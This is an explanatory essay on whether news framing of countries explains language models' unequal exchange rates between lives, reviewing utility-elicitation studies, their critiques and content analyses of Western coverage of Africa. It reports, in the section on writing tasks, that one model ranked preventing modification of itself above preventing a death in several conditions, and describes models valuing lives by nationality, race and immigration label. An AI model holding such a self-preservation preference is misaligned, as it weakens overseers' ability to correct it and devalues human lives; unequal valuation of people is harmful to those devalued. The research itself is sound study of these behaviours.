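# How the way nations are written about affects the moral valuations of language models

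## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large amount of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. When researchers force a model to choose between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or some number in another, its answers can imply that lives in some countries are worth more than lives elsewhere.

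The question arises from a finding about GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave it a long series of such choices and calculated exchange rates from the answers. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that count as much as one life in another in a model's choices. Nigeria ranked first among the eleven countries on their chart and Pakistan second. India, Brazil, China and Japan followed, then four European countries, and the United States came last. About ten American lives counted as much as one Japanese life. In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium (2025) put the rate at roughly twenty American lives to one Nigerian life. Arctotherium also reran the experiment with newer models and found that country rankings differed widely from model to model.

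Mazeika and colleagues did not establish where GPT-4o's ordering came from. They noticed that larger models have similar values and suspected that the cause is pretraining data, the text from which these models first learn, but they did not test this. They also offered it to explain why models agree with each other, not why Nigeria ranks above the United States. The claim that a country's rank comes from the way people write about that country goes much further and needs its own evidence.

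### From text to model

A corpus is a body of text that someone collects for study or uses to train a model. It can be a linguist's folder of newspaper articles or an AI developer's enormous collection of web pages. Before training, software splits the corpus into tokens, which are usually common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole corpus. In symbols, it lowers the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. This formula does not distinguish facts from phrasing. If journalists often put "flood-hit" in front of "Pakistan", learning that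 pattern improves the model's predictions, just as learning the name of Pakistan's capital does.

Post-training is what developers do afterwards to turn this predictor of text into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvements in AI to this stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) sets out the steps for several models whose training data are public. One of them, OLMo 2, went through three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation then shows it pairs of answers and moves it towards the preferred one. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model earns a reward for correct answers to problems that software can check, such as sums. Other developers order the steps differently, and one version of the later OLMo 3 skips supervised fine-tuning.

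Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. For the Olmo 3 models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, or about 130 to one. Another 150 billion tokens came in between, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, lists a good deal of mathematics and program code among them. Most of what such a model has processed about Nigeria or Norway therefore probably came from pretraining. That makes pretraining a natural place to look for the source of the model's moral valuations, but volume is a poor guide to influence, since post-training comes last and works directly on how the model answers questions.

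Framing, a term from the study of news, is the selection and emphasis by which a text presents a country, for example as a victim, a threat or a market. The usual reference, Entman's *Framing* (1993), describes it as picking out some aspects of reality and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Two accurate reports on the same famine can differ in framing if one dwells on a corrupt ministry and the other on a mother at a feeding station.

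Content analysis is the systematic coding of texts, by people or software, to measure their content and how it is presented. A researcher might sample a thousand articles that mention Pakistan, write rules for sorting them into security, disaster, business and sport, and have two people apply the rules separately to see whether they agree. Without some procedure like this, the claim that the press portrays Pakistan as dangerous is only an impression.

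### Four links

The hypothesis is a chain, and it can break at any of four places.

1. Texts frame countries differently. Coverage of one country may dwell on hunger and aid while coverage of another dwells on elections and share prices. This fails if the contrast is slight, or if it washes out once football reports and encyclopaedia entries join the news in the corpus.
2. The difference shows up in word patterns. The pattern that matters most is collocation, which means that two words appear near each other more often than their separate frequencies would predict. This fails if the framing works mainly through irony, or through what writers leave out, since neither leaves much trace in the words around a country's name.
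3. The model learns those patterns. This fails if training leaves the model with the facts about a country and little of the tone, or if post-training removes the tone later.
4. The patterns affect the model's moral choices. A model could complete "flood-hit" with "Pakistan" every time and still decide whom to save on other grounds entirely.

Collocation is simple to compute. Suppose "relief" appears in one of every 1,000 paragraphs of a corpus and "Pakistan" in one of every 500. If the two words occurred independently, they would appear together in about one paragraph in 500,000. If they actually appear together in one in 50,000, that is ten times as often as expected by chance.

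Evidence for one link does little to support the others. Even a careful content analysis of British newspapers can show that they write about Africa in a particular way without showing whether any model learned to do the same. The uncertainties also compound. Someone who thinks each link is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole chain at about 41 per cent. OpenAI has not published the corpus behind GPT-4o, so outsiders can examine the text side only in stand-ins, such as newspaper archives or the training data of open models like Olmo 3.

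### Three explanations and one country

Even if all four links hold, it still matters which word patterns affect the model's valuations, and in which direction. The sentiment explanation is that a model values people more when the text around mentions of their country is more favourable. The need explanation is that a model prefers to save people whose country the text links to suffering and rescue. The moral-argument explanation is that a model repeats explicit written arguments for giving priority to people in poor countries, in which case the framing of any particular nation may hardly matter.

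Pakistan shows how much these can differ. Floods there affected up to 20 million people in the summer of 2010. The United Nations struggled to raise the $460 million it wanted for six million of the victims, and a UN spokeswoman blamed an "image deficit" among the Western public, according to AFP's *Pakistan’s ‘image deficit’ hurting aid flow* (2010). AFP's *Pakistan's image deficit hurts funds appeal* (2010) reported that some aid officials attributed the deficit to perceived links with the Taliban and terrorism. Colorlines' *Pakistan's Flood Victims Drown in Stereotypes of Terrorism and Graft* cites a poll from that June in which 78 per cent of Americans had a mostly unfavourable view of the country.

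The image was probably only one of the causes. A digest of *New York Times* reporting by the health-policy organisation KFF also lists a relatively low death toll, donor fatigue and thin news coverage. Brookings' *An estimated 20 million Pakistanis in desperate need* counted about 730 print stories ten days into the floods, compared with well over 3,000 by the same point in almost every other major disaster.

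A corpus that includes text from that summer describes Pakistan both as a security threat and as a flood victim. If the sentiment explanation is right, a model should rank Pakistani lives low. The flood reports would not raise the sentiment score, because a program that counts favourable and unfavourable words marks "drowned" and "homeless" as unfavourable, just as it marks "extremist". If the need explanation is right, the same reports should make the model rank Pakistani lives higher, because they associate the country with people in danger and appeals for help.

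GPT-4o's choices rank Pakistan second of eleven countries. This is some evidence against the sentiment explanation, at least in its simple form. It does not establish the need explanation, because Pakistan is poor and written arguments for helping the poor would also raise its rank.

The result also depends on what researchers ask. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much compensation a person should get for a 60-minute delay to an appointment, changing only the person's country. The models recommended the most for Europeans and mostly the least for Africans, which is close to the reverse of the order in which GPT-4o valued lives. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* uses different questions again, having models rank countries by how much they trust each one to be a force for good and how much they would welcome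 its influence.

A model's valuations also depend on the surrounding task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) embedded the same choices in different jobs, such as drafting a news article or a Reddit post, and found that exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. They point out that pretraining mixes sources with very different values, so there is little reason to expect a model to have a single consistent outlook. A general preference for some countries over others is therefore not an adequate explanation. If wording is the cause, it has to raise the value a model places on Nigerians when the question is about saving lives without also raising it when the question is about paying for time.

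### Knowing that a country is poor

Differences in wages could explain the result on time without any slanted wording. Wages are lower in most African countries than in Europe, and a model that has this information and prices an hour by local wages will recommend less for an hour in Lagos. The same could be true of the choices about lives, so it is important to distinguish a model's information that a country is poor, which it can use in reasoning, from an association left by wording. Such an association draws the model from the country's name towards words such as "aid", "crisis" and "rescue", regardless of the meaning of the sentence in which the name appears.

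Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, showed that a model can learn which words occur together without learning the fact that relates them. They invented countries and capital cities, and made each city famous for a real animal such as the lion, so that the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They then trained existing models on these facts using two separate sets of texts. One set stated each fact outright in ten different phrasings, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. The other set conveyed each fact indirectly. A passage would give several cities a colour each and then add that Andoria's capital was the green one, so that the right city appeared alongside the country no more often than the wrong ones did.

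They then compared the probability each model gave to "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". Models trained on the plain statements gave it about the same probability in both cases. These models had learnt that the words go together, but very little about what the sentence means. For models trained on the indirect texts, adding "not" changed the probability.

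The gap also appeared in reasoning. With Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, both versions scored 100 per cent on simple questions. On questions that required combining two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, the plainly trained version scored 38.8 per cent and the other 92.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also found that word co-occurrence was stored mostly in the middle layers of the network and usable facts in the lowest third.

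These were invented capitals, learnt in a short period of extra training, so they are weak evidence of how a model treats Nigeria after training on trillions of tokens. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models trained on speech addressed to children, the learning of links between words and the surrounding scene followed co-occurrence at first but diverged from it as the models came to rely on richer features. A large model may well have moved beyond simple word-pairing for a country as heavily documented as Pakistan. The distinction still applies, as does the kind of test that reveals it. A model with a bare association would link a country to hunger even in a sentence that says there is no hunger there.

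Models acquire both knowledge and associations from text, so showing that the corpus affects a model's choices would not show which of the two is responsible. Suppose GPT-4o favours a Nigerian patient because it has learned that Nigeria is poor and applies a rule about helping the worse off. A table of national incomes in the corpus could then have produced the same choice, and the style of foreign news coverage would be irrelevant. If the choice comes from association, the style is the cause, and the same facts in different words should have led to a different ranking.

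Poor countries are usually the ones that appear in aid appeals, so a correlation between aid vocabulary and a high valuation could reflect either how a country is written about or what the model knows about its poverty. Comparing countries that are about equally poor but written about very differently helps separate these explanations, because knowledge of poverty alone would not lead a model to rank one of them above the other.

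## How language models trade off lives by country

If asked directly, GPT-4o may well answer that it doesn't value one country's people over another's. Mazeika and colleagues therefore inferred its exchange rates between lives in different countries from many small choices. The inference takes several steps, and the results, especially the sizes of the rates, depend heavily on how the question is worded.

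### From choices to exchange rates

Each question presents two outcomes as observations about the state of the world. The model must answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which implied state it would prefer. In the experiment on countries, each outcome is that some number of people from one country are saved from a terminal illness. For example, 10 people from Japan might be saved in one outcome and 100 people from the United States in the other.

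Models often choose one letter more often than the other, regardless of which outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues corrected for this by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers. In most experiments they also repeated each prompt ten times, since the model picks its answer partly at random. A model that always answers "A" in both orders gets 50 per cent for each outcome, which they count as indifference. As evidence, they report that averaging over the two orders made the fitted results much better at predicting choices they had held back. This is a good reason to average, but it doesn't show that the habit of answering "A" expresses indifference, because removing the habit would improve the predictions either way.

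The next step turns the percentages into utilities, which are numbers for how strongly the model favours each outcome. They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as varying from one occasion to the next around an average $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

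where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 50 per cent when the two averages are equal and about 84 per cent when the fraction in brackets is 1. Software looks for the averages and variances that best reproduce all the choices together. It does not need every possible pair. It starts with a random selection and then adds pairs whose utilities look close and which it has rarely compared.

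At this point each country has several utilities, one for each number of people saved. Through these points they fitted a curve,

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

in which $N$ is the number of people, $a$ is how quickly utility rises with that number, and $b$ is the height of the curve. The logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. They left out any case that the curve fitted poorly. The exchange rate between two countries comes from finding the numbers of lives at which their curves reach the same height. When the two slopes differ, the answer depends on the starting number, so they combined the comparisons in both directions to get a single rate.

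Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has to choose between saving 10 Japanese people and 10 Americans. It picks the Japanese ten times out of ten when they are option A and seven times out of ten when they are option B, which is 85 per cent overall. If both variances are 0.5, the square root in the formula is 1, and 85 per cent corresponds to a utility gap of 1.04. Suppose also that both curves have a slope of 0.45, with $b = 0$ for Japan and $b = -1.04$ for the United States. Ten Japanese lives then have a utility of $0.45 \times \ln 10$, or about 1.04. For $N$ American lives to have the same utility, $0.45 \ln N$ must equal 2.08, so $N$ is about 100. A hundred American lives therefore count as much as ten Japanese lives, an exchange rate of ten to one.

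This imaginary model's rate is ten to one even though it still saved the Americans 15 per cent of the time when the numbers were equal. Had it picked the Japanese 60 per cent of the time instead of 85, the rate would have been about 1.8 to one. The rate depends just as much on the slope, which measures how strongly the model's choices respond to the number of people saved. With a slope half as steep, the same 85 per cent would produce a rate of about 100 to one. A large exchange rate can therefore come from either a strong preference between countries or a weak response to numbers, and the rate alone does not distinguish them.

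### GPT-4o's ranking

The four European countries on the chart fall between Japan and the United States, in the order Italy, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The list runs roughly from poorest to richest by income per person, with Nigeria at the top and the United States at the bottom, so the order alone cannot show whether the models' valuations reflect how countries are written about or how wealthy they are.

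The sizes of the gaps follow income less closely. If one Japanese life equals ten American lives and one Nigerian life equals twenty, then one Nigerian life equals only about two Japanese lives. Japan is much closer in income to the United States than to Nigeria, but the gap in GPT-4o's choices is larger between Japan and the United States than between Japan and Nigeria. Nigeria's need alone would leave most of the spread unexplained.

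Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the model's utilities survive superficial changes to the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and inserted the questions into long software-engineering logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. However, the general set of outcomes is very mixed, including receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. Any sensible set of answers will put the asteroid near the bottom, and this alone raises the correlation. A high correlation over such a list could therefore hide considerable changes in how the countries are ranked.

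### Spelling out who dies

One critic reran the released code and then changed the wording of the options. The original options mention only the people who are saved. The new ones also say who dies, so one option has the Nigerians saved and the Americans dying, and the other has the reverse. If the model already understood the question as a choice between two groups, the new wording should not affect its choices.

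It greatly changed the size of the rates. The table gives the value of a life in each country, with a Japanese life set at 1.

| Wording | Nigeria | Japan | United States | American lives per Nigerian life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.87 | 1 | 0.16 | about 12 |
| Deaths spelled out | 1.21 | 1 | 0.60 | about 2 |

The same change reduced GPT-4o's rate from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The order of Nigeria, Japan and the United States stayed the same. The critic doubted that the remaining religious gap was distinguishable from equality, given the noise in the method. For example, the fitted utilities sometimes ranked receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000.

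The critic suggested that the model may treat the two options as news reports and pick the one that would be better news. News about a saved life also carries information about the rest of the world. A report that a Nigerian has survived malaria is simply good news, because malaria is common in Nigeria, but a report that an American has survived it is more ambiguous, because it suggests that malaria may be spreading in the United States. Someone could therefore prefer the first report without valuing Americans less.

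The paper's first author replied that the prompt deliberately asks about states of the world. The team had added the phrase "who would otherwise die" to check whether differences in healthcare between countries were producing the result, and the size of the rates had hardly changed. The author said that people die of terminal illnesses everywhere, so learning that some people in a country have one reveals little about that country. The author also argued that the added phrase makes clear that only one group survives.

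This explains the malaria example better than it explains the table. If the original wording already made the choice clear, spelling it out should not have cut the gap between Nigeria and the United States from twelve to two. It is also unclear which wording produced the published chart. The critic found versions with and without the added phrase in the released code, and the notebook that draws the chart loads the version without it. Arctotherium (2025), who used the same code, attributes the chart to a measure called "deaths".

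The news reading matters for the hypothesis about text because it explains how a country could affect a model's choice without the model ranking people morally. A model that associates Nigeria with poor hospitals might treat a recovery there as a sign that things are improving. Its choice would then depend on what it has learned about Nigeria, but would look the same as if it valued Nigerian lives more.

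Perhaps most importantly, the first author also conceded that the exchange rates move much closer to 1 when the model reasons in writing before it answers. The author compared the two sets of results to quick and slow thinking in people, and accepted that the model has no single set of utilities that holds in every situation. GPT-4o produced the striking rates when it had to answer immediately with one letter.

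Another critic questioned whether these answers show that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life. Most people would take that claim as a prediction about how the model would behave, for instance when giving military advice, comparing charities or setting safety standards for workers. The experiment did not test GPT-4o in such situations. The first author answered that a person who expresses hatred for a country is worrying even without evidence that they would harm anyone from it. That is a fair reason to study the answers, but they do not measure what the model would do.

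### Allowing the model to express no preference

All these questions force the model to favour someone. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested what happens when it doesn't have to. They formed every pair from the same eleven countries and presented each pair in both directions three times. In one version, GPT-4o answered on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. In the other, they removed the middle point, so each of the four remaining answers favoured one side.

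When GPT-4o could choose the middle point, it did so every time, so all eleven countries received the same score. Without that option, it again favoured some countries over others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model's answers depend largely on how researchers ask the question, and warn against treating the answers as biases built into the model.

The result rules out the simplest reading of the exchange rates, in which GPT-4o has a strong preference and states it whenever it can, but it does not show that the ranking is random. If GPT-4o were indifferent, it could answer a forced question by choosing at random or by always favouring the option in the same position, and either way the countries would come out equal on average. Something that varies by country must therefore be influencing the forced answers. The follow-up experiment also used a much simpler scoring method, averaging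 ratings without utilities or logarithmic curves, so the complicated statistics in the original experiment did not create the inequality.

A model that answers "no preference" may be nearly indifferent between countries, so that a weak association decides its answer only when it has to pick one. Or it may have learned in post-training that treating nationalities equally is the right answer, and give that answer when it is available. These two explanations are hard to distinguish from the model's answers alone. In both cases, an association in the training text could affect the model's choice when it has to pick a country but not when it can answer "no preference".

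The same study found that small changes in format also affect models' answers to opinion surveys. Khan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o, 180 questions from international surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the words, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between human respondents in different countries.

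### Changing the task around the question

People seldom ask a model a bare A-or-B question. The choice usually comes up while the model is writing something for them, as in the tasks that Trhlik and colleagues used. They tested five models from developers in the United States, China and France: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The four tasks were a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script, and a fifth condition had no task. One line at the top of the prompt named the task, and another after the options told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing.

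In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked language models which of two countries is better on a given trait, using fifteen countries and six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people, and the other two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual. For each model and trait, they compared the answers between every pair of tasks, and found a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning in 3 of 30, and changing how randomly the model picks its words in 8 of 150.

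The experiment partly repeated an audit that had found ChatGPT leaned towards rich countries. The five models tested here shared no common lean. On matters of taste, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models favoured countries of the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Compared with its own average, every model moved towards the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when it had no task. The gap in average rank between the two groups moved by 1.9 places out of fifteen on matters of taste and by 0.4 on the factual traits.

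These questions are about liking and knowledge. The second experiment comes closer to the exchange rates, because it repeated the utility method with fifty outcomes, including money, animals, world events and human lives. The outcomes about people were preventing one death, or adding one year of life, in each of seven world regions, not in individual countries.

Over all fifty outcomes the order barely changed with the task, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Among the outcomes about human life it was much less steady, as the lowest correlation between any two tasks shows:

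| Model | Lowest rank correlation for human-life outcomes |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 |

This supports the suspicion that a high overall correlation can hide changes in how lives are ranked. The instability is far from universal, though, since Claude kept nearly the same internal order whatever it was writing. Even that figure may slightly overstate Claude's consistency, because if it always ranks preventing a death above adding a single year of life, the correlation will be high even when the regions swap places.

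How much Claude valued lives relative to other things varied by condition. When it was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions Claude ranked preventing a modification of itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions.

Trhlik and colleagues calculated the median 2.47-fold shift in exchange rates over all pairs of outcomes, and most of those pairs involve money, animals or world events. For each pair, they divided one utility by the other in each of the five conditions, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. The median ranged from 1.69 for the smaller Llama model to 3.68 for Claude. When they compared lives with large sums of money, the typical shift was only about 1.9-fold.

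A ratio of two utilities is also different from an exchange rate in lives. In the invented example above, ten Japanese lives had a utility of 1.04 and ten American lives had a utility of about zero. Dividing the first by the second gives an enormous number, although the exchange rate was only ten. Trhlik and colleagues fixed zero as the utility of no change, and any outcome with a utility near zero will produce unstable ratios. This probably helps explain why a tenth of the pairs shifted by a factor of around 22 or more. Their results are good evidence that the size of a model's valuations depends on the task, but they do not establish that the number of American lives per Nigerian life changes by a factor of 2.47.

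The models reasoned in writing before every choice and still ranked lives by country. A repeat of the experiment with one-token answers gave the same general pattern. Reasoning may shrink the gaps between countries, as it reportedly did for GPT-4o, without removing the ranking.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a finding confined to it would be mostly of historical interest. Arctotherium therefore reran the experiment in 2025, noting that none of the models in the original study was still near the frontier.

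The clearest comparison is with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AIgazine's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Sparks Ethical Concerns Over Unequal Moral Weighting Across Countries* reports figures from Arctotherium's chart. With a British life set at 1, a Nigerian life came out at 10.8, an Indian life at 4.2, a Pakistani life at 3.3, a Chinese life at 2.6, a Brazilian life at 1.3 and a German life at 0.4. The ranking of these seven countries matches GPT-4o's except for three swaps between adjacent places: India with Pakistan, China with Brazil, and the United Kingdom with Germany. The rank correlation between the two models is 0.89.

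The two models' rankings match closely, even though the models come from different companies. The match is closest for the broad groups, with Nigeria first, South Asia next, China and Brazil in the middle and Europe below. Exact positions are less reliable. Pakistan is above India in one ranking and below it in the other, so there is little point in trying to explain either order.

Most of Arctotherium's other comparisons involved race, sex and immigration status. Arctotherium found that most models valued white people and men less than other groups, and that only Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, treated people roughly equally. The Claude models were the most similar to GPT-4o, with clear differences between all the groups. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 valued non-white groups about equally and white people far less. Although these comparisons were not between countries,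 they make it unlikely that every model ranks nationalities as finely as GPT-4o does.

Grok's results are hard to explain by pretraining alone. Developers train on much of the same public text, so a pattern that comes directly from that text should appear in nearly every model. Arctotherium suspected that xAI had produced the equal treatment on purpose. If so, later training can remove or override the text's effect, and the pattern's absence from Grok does not show that the text had no effect on other models.

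In the immigration test, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other group and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. GPT-5 valued the immigrant groups about equally, except for "illegal aliens", whom it placed well below the rest. Facts about the group cannot explain the difference between the two labels, because both refer to the same people.

The hostile label has the lower value, which fits the sentiment explanation. Pakistan's high rank in GPT-4o is harder to reconcile with that explanation, and suggests that more than one kind of association may affect the valuations. A writer who chooses "illegal aliens" usually reveals an attitude, and a model trained to continue text may learn to reproduce that attitude along with the phrase. But friendly and hostile writers both use the name "Pakistan", so any association with it has to come from the surrounding text.

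The evidence for 2026 models is less direct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in the experiment on writing tasks, which used regions of the world rather than countries. The country rankings on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, but they measure trust. A model could trust Norway more than Nigeria and still choose to save a Nigerian over a Norwegian, so these rankings cannot be used as exchange rates between lives.

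### What needs explaining

The order of countries is a better target for explanation than the size of the rates. When the wording changed, Nigeria remained above Japan, and Japan above the United States, but the gap between first and last shrank from about twelve to two. The broad order also appears in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An explanation that predicts the order but not the twenty-to-one rate misses very little, because no particular rate has stayed the same when the question changed.

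The evidence for a stable order is still thin. It comes from three countries in the rewording test and seven in the comparison with Claude, and it applies to choices in which the model has to favour someone. Qwen and the Llama models rank the lives of people in different regions differently when the writing task changes, so they may have no fixed ranking to explain. Some models, including GPT-4o, do tend to favour people from poorer countries when forced to choose, and that tendency needs an explanation. An association too weak to affect an open-ended answer could be enough to produce it.

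## How Western news writes about Africa

If associations in text push models towards saving Nigerians, text about Nigeria must differ from text about Germany or the United States. Scott, in *The myth of representations of Africa*, examined the research behind the common belief that Western news portrays Africa as violent, poor and sick, and found far less of it than critics of the coverage assume.

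Scott searched for every English-language study published between January 1990 and April 2014 that systematically analysed how American or British media portray Africa, and found 163. More than half dealt with one or more of six countries: South Africa, Rwanda, Sudan, Kenya, Sierra Leone and Somalia. Nigeria was not among the six, and 28 countries had no study of their own. Researchers had also concentrated on disasters. Of the 19 studies on Rwanda, 18 concerned the 1994 genocide and its aftermath, and five of the eight on Ethiopia concerned the famine of 1984.

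This makes it easy to mistake the researchers' interests for the journalists'. One of Scott's examples is Susan Moeller's book *Compassion Fatigue* (1999), whose four sets of case studies Moeller picked to match the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse: pestilence, famine, death and war. Another scholar later cited the book as evidence that news research consistently finds Africa portrayed as backward and violent. Scott concluded that the existing studies were too narrow to support a general claim that coverage of Africa is either gloomy or hopeful.

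### Three standard criticisms

The media scholar Nothias answered Scott by testing three common criticisms of Western coverage of Africa on 282 articles published in eight British and French newspapers between 2007 and 2012. The criticisms are that this coverage systematically refers to "darkness" and "tribalism", treats Africa as a single country, and relies mainly on Western voices. Nothias found that none of these was a systematic pattern, though there was some support for the claim that coverage treats Africa as a single country.

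In *Beyond Afro-pessimism?*, the thesis behind the article, Nothias (2015) found words for tribalism in 8 per cent of the newspaper articles and words for darkness in 6 per cent. British newspapers quoted about twice as many African sources as Western ones, and French newspapers quoted the two equally often. However, 47 per cent of the articles lumped African countries together in some way, for instance by presenting Ghana's history as the story of modern Africa. A third of the articles were about the whole continent, which accounts for much of this.

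When news articles treat African countries as interchangeable, a language model could apply its associations with "Africa" to Nigeria. Nothias cites a count by the data journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril of *Guardian* articles published since the start of 2012. In that count, 8,601 articles mentioned Africa without naming any country, compared with 2,783 for Asia. Only 2,343 mentioned Nigeria.

The colonial stereotypes were rare in Nothias's sample, but grim vocabulary was common. Words for social and political instability appeared in 55 per cent of the articles, for violence and death in 49 per cent, for corruption in 38 per cent and for poverty in 34 per cent. Words for progress and achievement appeared in 21 per cent. Every article concerned an anniversary of independence, usually the fiftieth, which probably made the results gloomier. Journalists covering an anniversary are likely to ask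 what the country has to celebrate, and Nothias found that the celebrations tended to make the news when something went wrong, when they looked extravagant or when Western officials were involved.

### The tone of 139,012 articles

*Afro-Pessimist or Africa Rising?* (Bleich, Chugh and colleagues, 2020) is a much larger study. It covers 139,012 articles published from 1994 to 2018 in the American newspapers *USA Today*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, nearly half of them in *The New York Times*. These are all the articles containing the word "Africa", "African" or "Africans", except those that referred only to African Americans.

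To score the tone, they used eight existing lists of positive and negative words. For each list, software added up the scores of the listed words in an article and divided the total by the article's length. The average over the eight lists is the article's raw score, $v$. They then calculated

$$t = \frac{v - \bar{v}}{s}$$

where $\bar{v}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores of 48,135 articles, chosen at random from 17 American newspapers. An article with a tone of 0 is as positive as the average American newspaper article, and one with a tone of −1 is a standard deviation more negative. Bleich and colleagues call anything between −0.1 and 0.1 essentially neutral and anything below −0.5 strongly negative.

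The average tone was −0.14, which the paper describes as modestly negative, and 53 per cent of the articles were negative. Most articles in the comparison group are presumably about the United States, so the score is roughly the gap in tone between American newspaper text about Africa and about America. The gap is small, and its direction is the opposite of what the sentiment explanation requires, which is more favourable coverage of the countries that GPT-4o ranks highest.

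Tone did not improve over the 25 years. It averaged −0.16 in 1994 and −0.11 in 2018, and was close to zero in the best years, 2009 and 2010. Coverage was more negative when it was heaviest. In October 2014, at the height of reporting on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the 1,014 articles published had an average tone of −0.55. In August 1998, after the bombing of two American embassies in East Africa, the average was −0.58.

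Bleich and colleagues next tagged articles by theme with keyword lists. Since one article can cover war, government and disease at once, they ran a regression to estimate how much each of 14 themes shifts the tone when the other 13 stay the same. The table gives some of the results.

| Theme | Share of articles | Difference in tone before controls | Difference in tone after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
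| Conflict | 66% | −0.66 | −0.57 |
| Government | 67% | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Political problems | 15% | −0.49 | −0.20 |
| Disease | 21% | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| Poverty | 20% | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Sport | 18% | +0.46 | +0.31 |
| Culture | 62% | +0.75 | +0.49 |

Conflict, which here includes crime and terrorism as well as war, has by far the largest negative effect on tone. The one-third of articles with no conflict words had an average tone of +0.29, clearly more positive than American newspaper articles in general. Some of the effect comes from the method, because any list of negative words will include many words for violence. But such a list should also include words like "famine" and "epidemic", so the small effects of disease and poverty are more surprising.

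### Suffering without a negative tone

Bleich and colleagues attribute the mild tone of disease articles to their clinical style. An article on malaria may be mostly about diagnostic kits, laboratories and health organisations. Articles mentioning Ebola were an exception, with an average tone of −0.98, but they made up fewer than 2 per cent of the articles. The keyword "poor" may have diluted the poverty result, because it also appears in phrases like "poor visibility".

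The effect disappeared entirely in *The News about Africa*, a separate analysis by the Media Portrayals of Minorities Project that scored 24,105 *New York Times* articles from 2008 to 2017 against a similar benchmark. The most negative articles referred to violence, war, terrorism, corruption and state failure. Once the analysts controlled for these topics, articles that mentioned disease or poverty were neutral. The two analyses used different word lists, newspapers and years, and disease appeared in 41 per cent of articles in one and 21 per cent in the other, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. In both analyses, violence and political breakdown account for far more of the negative tone than disease and poverty do.

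In the smaller analysis, over 70 per cent of articles mentioning disease contained words connected to intervention and aid, and 35 per cent contained words for helplessness, such as "desperate" or "vulnerable". The need explanation requires this kind of pattern.

These percentages show an association with disease, though, only if the words are less common in articles that don't mention it. Words about helplessness appeared in 27 per cent of all the articles, and disease in 41 per cent, so the helplessness words must have appeared in about 21 per cent of the articles without disease, which is substantially lower than the 35 per cent in articles that mention it. The analysts gave no overall figure for words about intervention and aid, so the 70 per cent could be normal for a *New York Times* article about Africa.

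These results mean researchers have to measure suffering and sentiment separately. If one country appears in the news mainly for vaccination campaigns and food deliveries, and another mainly for corruption trials, coverage of the first will be roughly neutral in tone and coverage of the second will be negative. A researcher who used negative tone to measure suffering would wrongly conclude that the text presents the second country as needier. If a model then preferred to save people from the first country, the researcher might reject the need explanation, even though it predicts that preference.

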